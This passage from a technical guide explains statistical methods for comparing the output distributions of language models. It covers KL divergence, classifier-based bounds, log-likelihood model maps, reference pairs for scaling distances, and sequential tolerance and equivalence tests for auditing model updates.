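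A tester also has to check that the probabilities describe what the program does when it writes. SGLang's built-in function for scoring finished text returned a probability of zero for 37% of the stories that SGLang had just written. To avoid this, Price and colleagues made each program write the given story again token by token and recorded the probabilities as it wrote.

### A map of 552 models

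If the goal is to compare hundreds of models, having each one write and score answers for every pair would be expensive. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, gave 552 models the same 10,000 prompts, each with a ready-made response. The models wrote nothing. For each response, the researchers computed the logarithm of the probability that the model would have written it, which gave every model a list of 10,000 numbers. They then subtracted the model's own average from its list. If $\xi_i$ and $\xi_j$ are the resulting lists for two models and *N* is the number of responses, then

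$$\mathrm{KL}(p_i,p_j)\approx\frac{1}{2N}\lVert \xi_i-\xi_j\rVert^2$$

The right-hand side is half the variance of the log probability ratio between the two models. In the yes-or-no example, with answers drawn from the 50% model, half the variance is 0.00503 and the true divergence is 0.00502. The approximation is accurate only when both models are close to the source of the responses. If the second model said "yes" 95% of the time, half the variance would be 1.08, but the true divergence would be 0.83 in one direction and 0.49 in the other.

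Because the responses are fixed, the models' sampling adds no noise, and the tester needs no text encoder. On the map, the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families form separate regions. The same model can appear at several positions, one for each way of writing the prompt. Adding "Let's think step by step" and repeating the prompt each moved the models in a regular way, and doing both moved them by close to the sum of the separate shifts.

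To check the approximation, Oyama and colleagues estimated KL divergence directly by having models write responses and comparing the probabilities of those responses. The two estimates ranked the pairs among eight models very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Among 24 more varied models the correlation was 0.83 overall, 0.91 for pairs within a family and 0.78 for pairs from different families. These checks used lists based on responses that the models had written themselves, so the checks do not directly test the ready-made responses behind the map. A rank correlation is also stronger evidence for the order of the distances than for their values in nats.

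The same caution applies to the 117 bits per text between training seeds, because Kishino and colleagues also used this approximation, and 117 bits is far outside the range where it is guaranteed to be accurate.

All 552 models have public weights, so the researchers could use them to score any text. The customer-service developer cannot do this with a model that returns only its own answers.

### A lower bound from text alone

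With only text, the developer can train a classifier to play the guessing game. No guesser can be right more than (1 + TV)/2 of the time, so a classifier with accuracy *a* shows that

$$\mathrm{TV}\ge 2a-1$$

The steps are simple:

1. Collect equal numbers of spring and autumn answers to the same questions.
2. Set some of the answers aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict which model wrote each one.
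4. Measure its accuracy on the answers set aside.

Step 2 is essential because a classifier can memorise its training answers and score 100% on them even if the models are identical. The bound also has to allow for chance in the test. If the classifier labels 600 of 1,000 independent test answers correctly, its true accuracy is at least about 57.5% with 95% confidence, so the developer can claim a TV of at least 0.15 rather than 0.20.

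An accuracy near 50% is weak evidence that two models behave alike, because the classifier may simply be poor. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, trained two classifiers, based on the small language models DistilBERT and RoBERTa, to distinguish the same two Qwen models. DistilBERT was right 77.8% of the time, which implies a TV of at least 0.56. RoBERTa was right 58.4% of the time, which implies a TV of at least only 0.17. RoBERTa's accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across three training runs with different random seeds, so a tester who had trained it once might have concluded that the models were nearly the same.

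### Bounded behavioural indistinguishability

Since a failed guesser proves little by itself, Hasan proposes that a claim of similarity should name the guessers it covers. The setting is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". In Hasan's game, a hidden coin flip decides whether the teacher or the student replies, and a guesser asks questions and then names the model. The student is indistinguishable from the teacher in the bounded sense if no permitted guesser beats chance by more than a stated margin. The definition has four parameters:

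- ε, the largest permitted advantage, meaning accuracy minus one half
- *q*, the number of questions that the guesser may ask
- *t*, the computation that the guesser may use
- 𝔸, the class of guessers that the claim covers

The claim also depends on the prompts. Hasan wrote 5,000 of them in ten categories, such as coding, summaries, conflicting instructions and safety, and used 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. In the Qwen pair, the teacher had 3 billion parameters and the student 0.5 billion. In the Llama pair, they had 3 billion and 1 billion. All four models date from 2024. Hasan trained each student on its teacher's answers with LoRA, then tested the students from before and after this training:

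| Student | Similarity to teacher | DistilBERT accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy | TV is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before | 0.788 | 77.8% | 58.4% | 0.56 |
| Qwen, after | 0.862 | 59.8% | 55.3% | 0.20 |
| Llama, before | 0.814 | 64.9% | 65.7% | 0.31 |
| Llama, after | 0.874 | 54.5% | 49.9% | 0.09 |

The second column is the average cosine similarity of embedded answers. The last column is calculated from the better classifier's average accuracy and is twice the advantage that Hasan reports.

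Training clearly made the students harder for these classifiers to recognise. The results do not establish that any student is indistinguishable, because Hasan tried only a few classifiers from a much larger class. A better classifier could only raise the figures in the last column.

These classifiers also labelled one answer at a time, so the results cover a single question. If DistilBERT were equally accurate on both Llama models and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 100 answers would be right about 82% of the time, compared with 54.5% for one answer. Two models can therefore have a small ε for one question and still be easy to tell apart after a hundred.

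Hasan also measured accuracy within each category and found averages of only 50.5% for Qwen and 50.7% for Llama. These figures are poor evidence for Hasan's suggestion that models can be recognisable overall but not within a category. A single classifier's overall accuracy is the weighted average of its category accuracies, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. But DistilBERT's overall accuracy is 59.8%, and the highest Qwen category is 58.3%. The category figures probably come from weaker classifiers or different test answers.

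In a separate experiment, Hasan showed a Llama model the Qwen teacher's and student's answers side by side and asked it to pick the teacher's. Hasan ran each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and kept only the cases in which the model chose the same answer both times. Its accuracy on these fell from 65.8% before training to 58.1% after. The discarded cases made up 36% of the total before training and 47% after. Counting them as 50% correct would reduce the two accuracies to about 60% and 54%. The formula 2*a* − 1 doesn't apply here, because comparing two answers side by side is a different and often easier task.

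### When recognisable does not mean worse

TV and KL divergence measure how easily models can be told apart, which can be very different from how much the difference matters. Suppose the customer-service model changes in one of two ways and otherwise stays the same. In the first case, it opens 90% of its answers with "Certainly!", up from 10%. In the second, it gives dangerous advice about a cleaning product in one answer in 1,000, up from one in a million.

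| Change | TV | Best guesser, one answer | KL divergence of new from old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with "Certainly!" | 0.8 | 90% | 1.76 nats |
| Gives dangerous advice | 0.001 | 50.05% | 0.006 nats |

The KL divergence for the harmless habit is about 300 times that for the dangerous one. But if the tool sends 100,000 answers a year, a model with the dangerous habit would give dangerous advice about 100 times a year, compared with once every ten years for the old model.

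In a milder example, Hasan raised the number of training answers from 500 to 4,000, and the Qwen student's similarity to its teacher rose steadily from 0.834 to 0.863. But the share of prompts on which both models refused or both complied barely changed, from 86.1% to 87.6%. Hasan therefore recommends measuring decisions to refuse or comply separately from the text.

To check whether a repeated phrase explains a high classifier accuracy, the developer can delete the phrase from all the answers and retrain the classifier. If accuracy falls from 90% to about 50%, the classifier was probably using mostly that phrase.

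Rare dangerous answers are harder to rule out. A TV below 0.001 would guarantee that their share had risen by less than one in 1,000. But the bound that gives a sample size of 738 answers for an error of 0.05 gives about 1.8 million for an error of 0.001, even with exact probabilities.

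## Reading a distance against known pairs and known consequences

Total variation and KL divergence have units that a reader can interpret directly, but a tester who has only text usually gets a score such as 0.21, which has no units. The tester can give this score a scale by comparing it with the distances between pairs of models whose differences are familiar, or by using models with known properties to learn what a distance of that size predicts.

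### Building a table of reference pairs

A reference pair is two models or settings whose difference the tester already understands. The customer-service developer could measure several of them and put the new distance in its place among them. The numbers here are invented:

| Pair | Distance | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Spring model and a second run of it | 0.09 | None |
| Spring model and a copy told to give a wrong refund period in one answer in ten | 0.09 | Unacceptable |
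| Spring model and a quantized copy | 0.11 | No extra errors |
| Last year's version and the spring model | 0.17 | Two formatting faults, since fixed |
| **Spring model and autumn model** | **0.21** | **Unknown** |
| Spring model and another company's model | 0.38 | Usable with a rewritten prompt |

Every row must use the same questions, system prompt, settings, number of replicates, encoder and formula. On this comparison, the autumn update is somewhat larger than the previous update and much smaller than a change of supplier. All the distances include noise, so the developer should subtract the squared noise floor from each squared distance and take the square root before calculating ratios. This reduces the update's distance from 0.21 to 0.19 and quantization's from 0.11 to 0.06, which means the update moved the average answers three times as far as quantization did. The uncorrected distances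 give a ratio of about two.

In the second row, the copy with the wrong refund period is no further from the spring model than a second run is, so a small distance in autumn would not be evidence that the refund answers are still right.

Ratios between scores also depend on whether the formula squares the distance. Suppose a share *p* of the answers to a question switches to a new kind of answer and the rest stay the same. The distance between averages is then *p* times what it would be if every answer had switched, while energy distance and squared MMD are *p*² times their full values. If one answer in ten switches, the distance between averages is a tenth of its full value, and the other two are a hundredth of theirs. A pair with four times the squared MMD of another pair may therefore have only twice as many changed answers.

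A good reference pair differs in one known way, and somebody has checked the consequences by reading the answers or counting the errors. Some pairs should be slightly closer together than the new pair and others slightly further apart, because a table that jumps from 0.09 to 0.38 is little help in interpreting a score of 0.21. Several pairs of each kind are better than one, because two updates or two quantized copies can differ from their originals by very different amounts. The tester must also be able to measure the pair again when the questions or the encoder change, which requires public weights or a model that the provider still offers. If only the saved answers remain, the tester can encode them again but can't ask new questions. Nobody outside the provider can quantize a closed model, so the developer would have to use a quantized pair from a model with public weights, where quantization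 may have a different effect.

### A published scale

Kishino and colleagues built a scale of this kind for KL divergence, using the probabilities that models gave to 10,000 fixed texts. The last five figures are medians:

| Pair | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| One model, 1,000 training steps apart, late in training | 0.01–0.05 |
| Same design and data, different random seeds | about 0.1 |
| Base model and fine-tuned version | 0.40 |
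| Original and 8-bit copy | 0.44 |
| Original and 4-bit copy | 0.49 |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 |

A difference of 0.1 would be large between neighbouring stages of late training and small between models of different types. In the table, 8-bit quantization appears to change a model about four times as much as retraining it from another seed, which many people would not expect, but the two rows come from different models. The seed comparison used small Pythia models, whose training data included the collection that the test texts came from, while the quantization rows used 50 popular models of many kinds. To compare the effects of two changes, a tester should make both to the same model.

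### Two lists from the same chatbot

The easiest reference pair to obtain is two runs of the same model, and it can change how we interpret a score. For *Are all LLMs the same?* (2025), Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, asked chatbots from OpenAI, Google and xAI for lists of 200 dates in world history. A list from ChatGPT and a list from Gemini had on average 14 events in common out of 100. Two lists from ChatGPT shared only 18, so most of the disagreement between the two chatbots also appears when ChatGPT repeats the task. The article gives no figure for two Gemini lists, which a full comparison would need. The data were also untidy, since the chatbots returned between 49 and 850 events when asked for 200.

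The lists also show that a scale made only from models cannot reveal an omission the models all share. Across more than 70,000 events, the fall of Rome appeared hundreds of times and the destruction of Hiroshima was in almost every set, but the fall of Angkor and the destruction of Benin City in 1897 never appeared. Kayser-Bril compares this limitation to a colour meter calibrated only on shades of grey, and cites work by Emily Wenger of Duke University, who found that people's responses varied much more than those of language models. The developer could add answers written by experienced staff as a further reference.

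### Thirty-two models and 10,000 prompts

The 496 pairs of models that Qiao and colleagues measured give a much fuller set of references. Their 32 models belong to the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families and have release dates from 2019 to early 2026, and the prompts come from 13 public benchmarks. Besides the mean per-prompt distance, the researchers compared the embedded answers in two other ways:

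- The compressed score starts from the list of 10,000 per-prompt distances for each pair of models. Principal component analysis finds the weighting of prompts that best captures how these lists vary from pair to pair, and the weighted sum becomes the score. Prompts that separate some pairs strongly and others hardly at all have the most influence.
- The Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy compares how each model's answers lie relative to one another, and ignores which answer belongs to which prompt.

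For the Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy, let $C_m[a,b]$ be the dissimilarity between model *m*'s own answers *a* and *b*. The method looks for a matching π between two models' answers that makes these internal dissimilarities agree as closely as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\sum_{a,b,c,d}\bigl(C_m[a,b]-C_{m'}[c,d]\bigr)^2\,\pi_{ac}\,\pi_{bd}$$

Here $\pi_{ac}$ is how much of answer *a* the matching assigns to answer *c*. This takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used only 256 of the prompts.

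| Method | Models whose nearest neighbour is in the same family | Rank correlation with the mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean per-prompt distance | 21 of 32 | 1 |
| Compressed score | 17 of 32 | 0.92 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein | 14 of 32 | 0.77 |

If nearest neighbours were random, only about 5 of the 32 would be in the same family, so all three methods detect family resemblance. The resemblance is weakest when the method ignores which prompt each answer came from.

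The mean distance between two models ranges from 6.8, for gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4.1-mini, to 111.8. The average distance from gpt-2 to the other models is 88.5. The two closest models were released more than two years apart, and another GPT model in the study came out between them, so a tester shouldn't assume that successive versions are the closest.

The study did not compare any model with a second run of itself, so there is no noise floor to compare the distance of 6.8 with. If a second run of gpt-4.1-mini had been 6 away from the first, most of the 6.8 could be ordinary variation between answers, whereas if it had been 1 away, the two models would clearly differ. Another 10,000 requests to one model would have mostly settled this.

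### Stable rankings, different numbers

In the study by Qiao and colleagues, changing the encoder left the ranking of pairs much the same, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 between rankings. Part of this agreement comes from the two outliers, gpt-2 and qwen-2.5-72b-instruct, which appear in 61 of the 496 pairs. If these 61 pairs always ranked highest and the other 435 were in random order, the correlation would still be about 0.32. To reach 0.92, the other pairs would need a correlation of about 0.88 among themselves, so the ranking is also stable among pairs that include neither outlier.

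A rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so two methods can correlate closely even when their scores differ greatly in size. The researchers also ran a check that kept a vector for every token instead of averaging them, and computed the squared MMD between two answers from these vectors. The rank correlation with the mean distance was 0.98, and 28 of the 32 models had the same nearest neighbour under both methods. The largest distance between two models was 111.8 on one scale and 0.317 on the other. For the same models and answers, a score of 0.3 is therefore almost the maximum on the second scale and close to zero on the first.

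Readers therefore can't compare a distance of 6.8 between two models with a 6.8, or a 0.3, from another study. To place a new model among the 32, a tester would have to give it the same prompts, use the same encoder without rescaling, and apply the same formula. A statement about order can carry over, for example that an update moved a model further than the distance between most pairs in its family. Even this may not hold with other prompts, because changing the encoder tests only one of the choices that affect the ranking.

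### Predicting a property from a model's position

Reference pairs show whether a distance is large compared with others. To learn what the distance implies, a tester needs labelled models, for which somebody has already measured the property of interest. The classifiers that sorted models by their training data or system prompts relied on such labels. A tester can predict a numerical property in the same way, by fitting a rule that estimates it from the labelled models' coordinates on a DKPS map that includes the new model. The tester should check the rule on labelled models left out of the fitting before using it on the new one.

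*Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* begins with a simple case. The researchers made 550 models from one Llama 2 model by placing a sentence about R. A. Fisher before every prompt. Half the sentences concerned his statistical work and half his support for eugenics. The researchers wanted to predict how often each model would answer "yes" when asked whether Fisher was great. The rate for a model's nearest neighbour on the map, which was built from 100 other questions about Fisher, usefully predicted the model's own rate. Using more questions improved the prediction for any number of models, but adding models helped little when there were few questions.

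The same paper then tested properties that matter more. Among the 50 Llama 2 variants with different training topics, it drew a line through the map to separate models with and without political training data. With ten political questions, a model's position along this line explained 37% of the variation in how much of that data it was trained on ($R^2$ = 0.37). With ten unrelated questions, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance (Kendall's tau of 0.08, p = 0.57). A position that separates two groups of models can be a poor guide to how much of the data a model was trained on, and may be no guide at all if the questions are unrelated to the topic.

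In a third test, with 58 base, fine-tuned and merged models of that period, the researchers predicted how toxic or biased a model's text was. With enough questions, the value for a model's nearest neighbour on the map was a better prediction than the average for the models related to that model by fine-tuning or merging.

### Predicting benchmark scores

The prediction works only if models that are close on the map also have similar scores. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, state this as an assumption. For some constant γ, any two models with scores *y* and *y′* and true positions ψ and ψ′ satisfy

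$$|y-y'|\le\gamma\,\lVert\psi-\psi'\rVert$$

If the measured positions are off by at most *c*, and the nearest labelled model is a measured distance δ away, then using that model's score as the prediction gives an error of at most γ(2*c* + δ). With γ = 0.5, *c* = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the error can't exceed 0.1.

The formula converts a distance into a limit on consequences, but nobody knows γ in advance. If two labelled models are 0.2 apart and score 0.70 and 0.60, γ is at least 0.5, and the next pair may show that it is larger. Distance can also be a weak predictor of consequences. For the Llama services, it explained only 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps.

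Helm and colleagues tried the idea on up to 95 models from 2024 or earlier, using tests of law, medicine, translation and mathematics. To predict a model's score, they fitted a straight-line formula to the eight map coordinates of the models from other developers. The method doesn't require marking the new model's answers, so it also works when marking is expensive. The table compares its average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, with that of two simpler methods: guessing the average score of the other models, and marking the new model's answers to the same few questions.

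| Test | Guess the average | Mark 16 answers | Map, 16 answers | Mark 64 answers | Map, 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (law) | 0.093 | 0.096 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.131 | 0.087 | 0.066 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| WMT-14 (translation) | 0.049 | 0.035 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.234 | 0.079 | 0.082 | 0.039 | 0.070 |

With 16 questions, the map had roughly half the error of marking the answers on law and translation. On mathematics, it was no better with 16 questions and clearly worse with 64. With a single question, comparing the map only with marking the answer exaggerates its benefit. On the law test, the map's error was 0.090 and marking's was 0.462, but guessing the average without asking the new model anything gave 0.093.

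Helm and colleagues later extended DKPS to models that answered different questions, and found a similar crossover across 18 tests. With one question per test, the average error was 0.137 for the map and 0.292 for marking. With eight questions, it was 0.109 for the map and 0.092 for marking, and a weighted average of the two predictions reduced the error to 0.073. The extended map could also use a model's answers to other tests to predict its score on a test it had not taken. With only ten models in the collection, the average error of these predictions was 0.120, compared with 0.139 for a method that used the known scores and no text.

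### How many labelled models, and which ones

The number of labelled models matters as much as the number of questions. When Helm and colleagues used only 20 labelled models, chosen at random, the median error on the law test was 0.088, but the worst errors were 0.404 on law and 0.427 on mathematics. A formula with eight coordinates and a constant has nine numbers to fit, so 20 models provide only about two observations for each. An error of 0.4 could make a model that passes a test look like one that fails it badly.

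The labelled models must also resemble the new one. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods that estimate a full benchmark score from at most 50 questions, using 19 benchmarks. These methods use marked answers rather than embedded text, but they also rely on similarity to known models. When the researchers split the models at random into known and new ones, a simple regression on 50 random questions reduced the error by an average of 37% compared with averaging the 50 marks. When the new models were the best performers and the known models were weaker, no existing method consistently beat the plain average. One method that the researchers adapted from other areas of statistics consistently beat it, but only modestly.

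Helm and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their nearest-neighbour method, which can never predict a score above the highest one among its labelled models. A developer should therefore mark a new model's answers directly if the model may be better than any tested before.

Labelled models also go out of date. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) predicted missing entries in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date and predicted the scores of the newest third, given three scores for each new model. Fitting the method to the middle third gave better predictions than fitting it to the oldest third. Removing the models whose scores most closely tracked the new model's made predictions worse. Removing all models from the same company had no clear effect at the strict significance level they used, though one of the two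 tests came close. This suggests choosing labelled models by how similar their results are to the new model's, regardless of company.

A few measurements on the new model can partly make up for old references. For 27 models, Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted only on earlier releases and then revealed some of the new model's own scores. The median error fell from 9.2 points with one revealed score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures somewhat understate the error because they count each revealed score as a prediction with no error, and ten revealed scores are a considerable part of the total.

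### When the scale itself changes

Tables of reference pairs age in the same way. In the 32-model study, newer models were on average closer to models from other families, with a correlation between distance and release date of −0.52 to −0.55 depending on the encoder. If this continues, a distance that was typical within a family in 2024 might be typical between rival companies' models two years later. The developer should date every row of the table and replace old pairs from time to time.

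The evidence for this trend is weaker than the four similar correlations suggest. All four come from the same answers. The trend may also depend heavily on gpt-2, which is more than three years older than any other model in the study and one of the two furthest from the rest. A single extreme point can strongly affect a fitted line, and Qiao and colleagues do not report the trend without gpt-2. They did find that several recent models from different companies were nearest neighbours, a result that does not depend on gpt-2.

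An extreme outlier also makes other distances look small when they are reported as a percentage of the largest one. Suppose that five current models are between 20 and 30 apart, so the largest distance is 30. After an old model that is 90 from all of them is added, 30 is only a third of the maximum, and anyone relying on the percentages will conclude that the five models are much alike. In the study, the closest pair's distance is only 6% of the maximum of 111.8, but that percentage depends more on the choice of models than on the pair. It is safer to compare a new distance with the reference distances just above and below it.

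### Equal distances in different directions

Tables of reference pairs and lists of distances don't record the direction of a change. Suppose that, on one question, a more formal tone moves the average embedding by (0.25, 0), and giving the wrong refund period in every answer moves it by (0, 0.25). Both changes have a distance of 0.25, but only the wrong refund period costs the shop money. In the experiment with sentences about Fisher, the first coordinate of the map separated the models with favourable sentences from those with unfavourable ones. A model midway between the two groups would be equally far from both, although one group would be much more likely to call Fisher great. Predictions from a map can use direction because they are based on positions rather than a single distance.

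The cosine similarity of two changes measures how closely their directions agree. If $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes in the models' tables of average embeddings, then

$$\cos(\Delta_1,\Delta_2)=\frac{\langle\Delta_1,\Delta_2\rangle}{\lVert\Delta_1\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_2\rVert}$$

where the numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Suppose the autumn update moves the average by (0.24, 0.07), which is again a distance of 0.25. Its cosine is 0.96 with the change in tone and 0.28 with the refund error, so the update looks mostly like a change in tone.

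The smaller part may still matter more. A shift of 0.07 towards the refund error is 28% of the full shift, as would happen if 28% of the answers now gave the wrong period. Another change could produce the same shift, so the developer should read the refund answers before drawing a conclusion.

Kishino and colleagues found that 8-bit quantization changed models of the same type in similar directions. The average cosine between the changes was 0.98 among eight Llama 2 models, 0.91 among seven Llama 3 models and 0.96 among nine Mistral models. Among nine models picked at random from all types, it was 0.67. A tester who knows the typical direction for a type of model could therefore check whether an unexplained change looks like quantization. These results contain no sampling noise, so cosines computed from embedded answers are unlikely to be as high.

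Noise in sampled answers can create agreement between directions. If the developer subtracts the same batch of spring answers from two later batches, the random error in the spring batch enters both differences. For two reruns of an unchanged model, the two differences would then have a cosine of about 0.5. Using a separate spring batch for each difference removes this effect.

To recognise a harmful direction, the developer first has to produce it. For example, they can instruct the spring model to give wrong refund periods, ignore the required format or promise discounts that don't exist, and record how each change moves the answers. If nobody has introduced a particular fault this way, its direction is unknown, and the developer can find the fault only by reading answers, starting with the questions on which the two models differ most.

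## Setting a tolerance and deciding

To decide whether to accept the autumn update, the developer needs a tolerance as well as the comparison with reference pairs. The tolerance is the largest distance they have decided to accept as unimportant. They also need a rule for cases where the data leave it unclear whether the true distance is above or below the tolerance.

### Who has to supply the evidence

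Let *D* be the true distance between two models and ε the tolerance. A tester can set up the comparison in two ways, with opposite null hypotheses:

$$\text{Tolerance test: } H_0\!: D\le\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{Equivalence test: } H_0\!: D\ge\varepsilon$$

| | Tolerance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | The difference is within the tolerance | The difference is at least as large as the tolerance |
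| What the evidence can establish | A change larger than the tolerance | A difference smaller than the tolerance |
| Error held to 5% | Reporting an important change when there is none | Declaring two models equivalent when they are not |
| Usual result with too little data | No alarm | No approval |

The last row gives people a reason to choose one test over the other. A provider who wants to claim that a model has not changed could run a tolerance test on a handful of answers and would almost certainly get no alarm. An equivalence test would require the provider to collect enough answers to rule out an important change.

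A tolerance test suits someone monitoring a live service, where every alarm takes hours of work, or a customer about to accuse a provider of substituting a model. An equivalence test suits someone for whom missing an important change is the worse mistake, such as a developer about to replace an approved model or a regulator deciding whether an approval still covers an updated one. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* traces the method to drug research, where the maker of a cheaper drug has to show that it works about as well as the existing one.

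### A tolerance test that allows checking at any time

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a tolerance test for people who can only send prompts and read answers. Each answer gets a behaviour score from 0 to 1. In their main experiments, the score is toxicity, as estimated by an automatic tool, Perspective API. The test compares the two models' distributions of scores over many prompts.

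The test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Send the next prompt to the baseline model and the current model, and score their answers as *b* and *b′*.
3. Convert both scores with φ, a small neural network trained only on earlier prompts. Its output is always between −½ and ½, and its training favours high values for the baseline's scores and low values for the current model's.
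4. Multiply the wealth by

$$\frac{1+\varphi(b)-\varphi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

5. If the wealth has reached 20, report a change. Otherwise, train the network on the new scores as well and go back to step 2.

The distance is the largest average value of φ(*b*) − φ(*b′*) that any permitted network can achieve. If the distance is at most ε, the factor in step 4 averages at most (1 + ε)/*e*^ε, which never exceeds 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, or 5%. This limit holds however often the tester looks, so the tester can check after each prompt and stop as soon as the result is clear.

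An ordinary test has no such protection, because each extra look at the data is another chance of a false alarm. Richter and colleagues illustrated this by repeating the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as data arrived from three unchanged models. It raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the models, while the betting test's highest rate was 4.2%. With only 24 runs per model, that is a difference between two false alarms and one, so the mathematical argument is much better evidence than the experiment.

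The tolerance slows the growth of the wealth. If φ(*b*) − φ(*b′*) were 0.1 on every prompt, the wealth would reach 20 after 32 prompts with no tolerance, after 67 with a tolerance of 0.05, and never with a tolerance of 0.1.

Real bets sometimes lose, which makes the test less sensitive than its tolerance suggests. Suppose every answer scores either 0 or 1 for toxicity, the two models' scores are independent, and the share of toxic answers rises from 10% to 20%. The distance is then about 0.10, but even the best bets raise the logarithm of the wealth by only about 0.02 per prompt, and the test subtracts the tolerance, ε, from it each time. With a tolerance of 0.03, the wealth would shrink on average, so the test would probably never report the change, even though the distance is more than three times the tolerance. The paper's proof that the test eventually detects a change requires the wealth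 to grow faster than the tolerance reduces it, and a distance above the tolerance doesn't ensure this. The limit on false alarms still holds, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the models are within tolerance.

Richter and colleagues propose the test for regulators as well as developers. A regulator who used it would have a guarantee against false accusations but none against missing a change.

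### How the tolerance changed the verdicts

With the tolerance at zero, the test detected deliberate damage well. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on unsafe answers and saved ten versions of each during training. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, using at most 2,000 prompts.

For the other experiments, they took each tolerance from a reference pair:

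| Tolerance | Reference pair | Models tested against the baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0038 | Llama 3 8B under two sampling settings | Five versions trained on unrelated tasks (toxicity) | The test flagged all five in every run |
| Up to 0.076 | Llama 3 8B and a version trained to refuse less | The same five versions (toxicity) | Detection fell, with consistently negative results at high tolerances |
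| 0.0072 | Llama 3 8B with and without worked examples in the prompt | Aya-23-8B (translation) | The test detected a change in nearly all of 32 runs, after 100 prompts |
| 0.0604 | Llama 3 70B with and without worked examples | Aya-23-35B (translation) | The test detected no change in 10 runs of up to 600 prompts |

An auditor could therefore pass or fail the same fine-tuned model by choosing a different reference pair. The two sampling settings behind the strictest tolerance differed considerably, with the temperature rising from 0.7 to 1.2, the length limit rising from 100 to 250 tokens, and another parameter becoming stricter. The less-refusing version was also a questionable upper reference, because one of the five versions, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic.

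The translation results also show that a tolerance can be too loose to catch an important change. Both tolerances accept any change no larger than the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. But examples helped the larger Llama model much more, so its tolerance was eight times as large. Aya-23-35B scored 0.1227 on a standard measure of translation quality, 55% above the Llama baseline's 0.0792. The test did not flag this difference, though it would matter to a user who cares about translation quality.

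The tolerances also depend on the amount of data. In a case study with damaged versions of Llama 3, the estimated distance kept rising as the network trained on more scores, until the researchers had used all their prompts. They therefore estimated each tolerance with a procedure that matched the batch size and length of the planned test. A tolerance of 0.0038 from this study does not apply to other studies.

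Finally, each audit covers one behaviour, so a toxicity audit could miss a model that has started giving the wrong refund period. To detect that change, the customer-service developer could score each answer 1 if it gives the correct period and 0 if it doesn't. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test is not designed to find backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. If no prompt contains the trigger, collecting more data won't reveal the backdoor.

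### Testing for equivalence

*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* assumes that two distributions differ by at least the tolerance, measured by the unsquared MMD, unless the data show otherwise. One version of the test treats the estimated distance as normally distributed and checks whether it is far enough below the tolerance. In simulations, it declared equivalence too often when the tolerance was small, because the estimate is far from normally distributed when the true distance is near zero.

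The paper's alternative uses the triangle inequality. The true distance between two models can't exceed the measured distance plus the distance of each sample from its own model:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)\;\le\;\mathrm{MMD}(\hat P,\hat Q)+\mathrm{MMD}(\hat P,P)+\mathrm{MMD}(\hat Q,Q)$$

Here $\hat P$ and $\hat Q$ are the two samples of answers. The last two terms are unknown, but resampling the answers shows how large their sum is likely to be. The test takes a value η that the sum exceeds only 5% of the time, and declares the models equivalent if the measured distance plus η is less than the tolerance. It controlled the error much better in simulations, but recognised true equivalence less often.

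Testers who don't know what tolerance to choose can use the paper's formula for one that gives the test a desired power:

$$\theta=\theta'+\eta_{0.95}+\eta_{0.80}$$

In this formula, θ is the tolerance, θ′ is the largest true distance at which the tester wants an 80% chance of a positive result, and $\eta_{0.80}$ is the 80th percentile of the sum of the two sampling errors. If θ′ is zero, the formula gives a tolerance that two identical models would pass at least 80% of the time.

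Such a tolerance reflects what the data can show, and it may be far larger than the user would accept. Suppose two models each answer a question "yes" half the time, and the tester collects 100 answers from each. With the exact-match kernel, $\eta_{0.95}$ is about 0.22 and $\eta_{0.80}$ about 0.16, so the tolerance is 0.385, which corresponds to a difference of 27 percentage points in the share of "yes" answers. With 10,000 answers per model, the tolerance would fall to 0.0385, or 2.7 points, even though the customers' needs are the same. The formula is most useful in planning, because a developer who can accept a difference of at most 3 points can use it to see that 100 answers will not be enough.

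### Fixing the tolerance from the intended use

It is better to base a tolerance on the decision that depends on it. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, study whether simulations with language models reproduce the effects found in experiments on people. They recommend deriving the tolerance from the intended use, in the units of the quantity compared, before seeing the results. They declare a match when the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between minus and plus the tolerance. This corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, because a 90% interval leaves 5% at each end.

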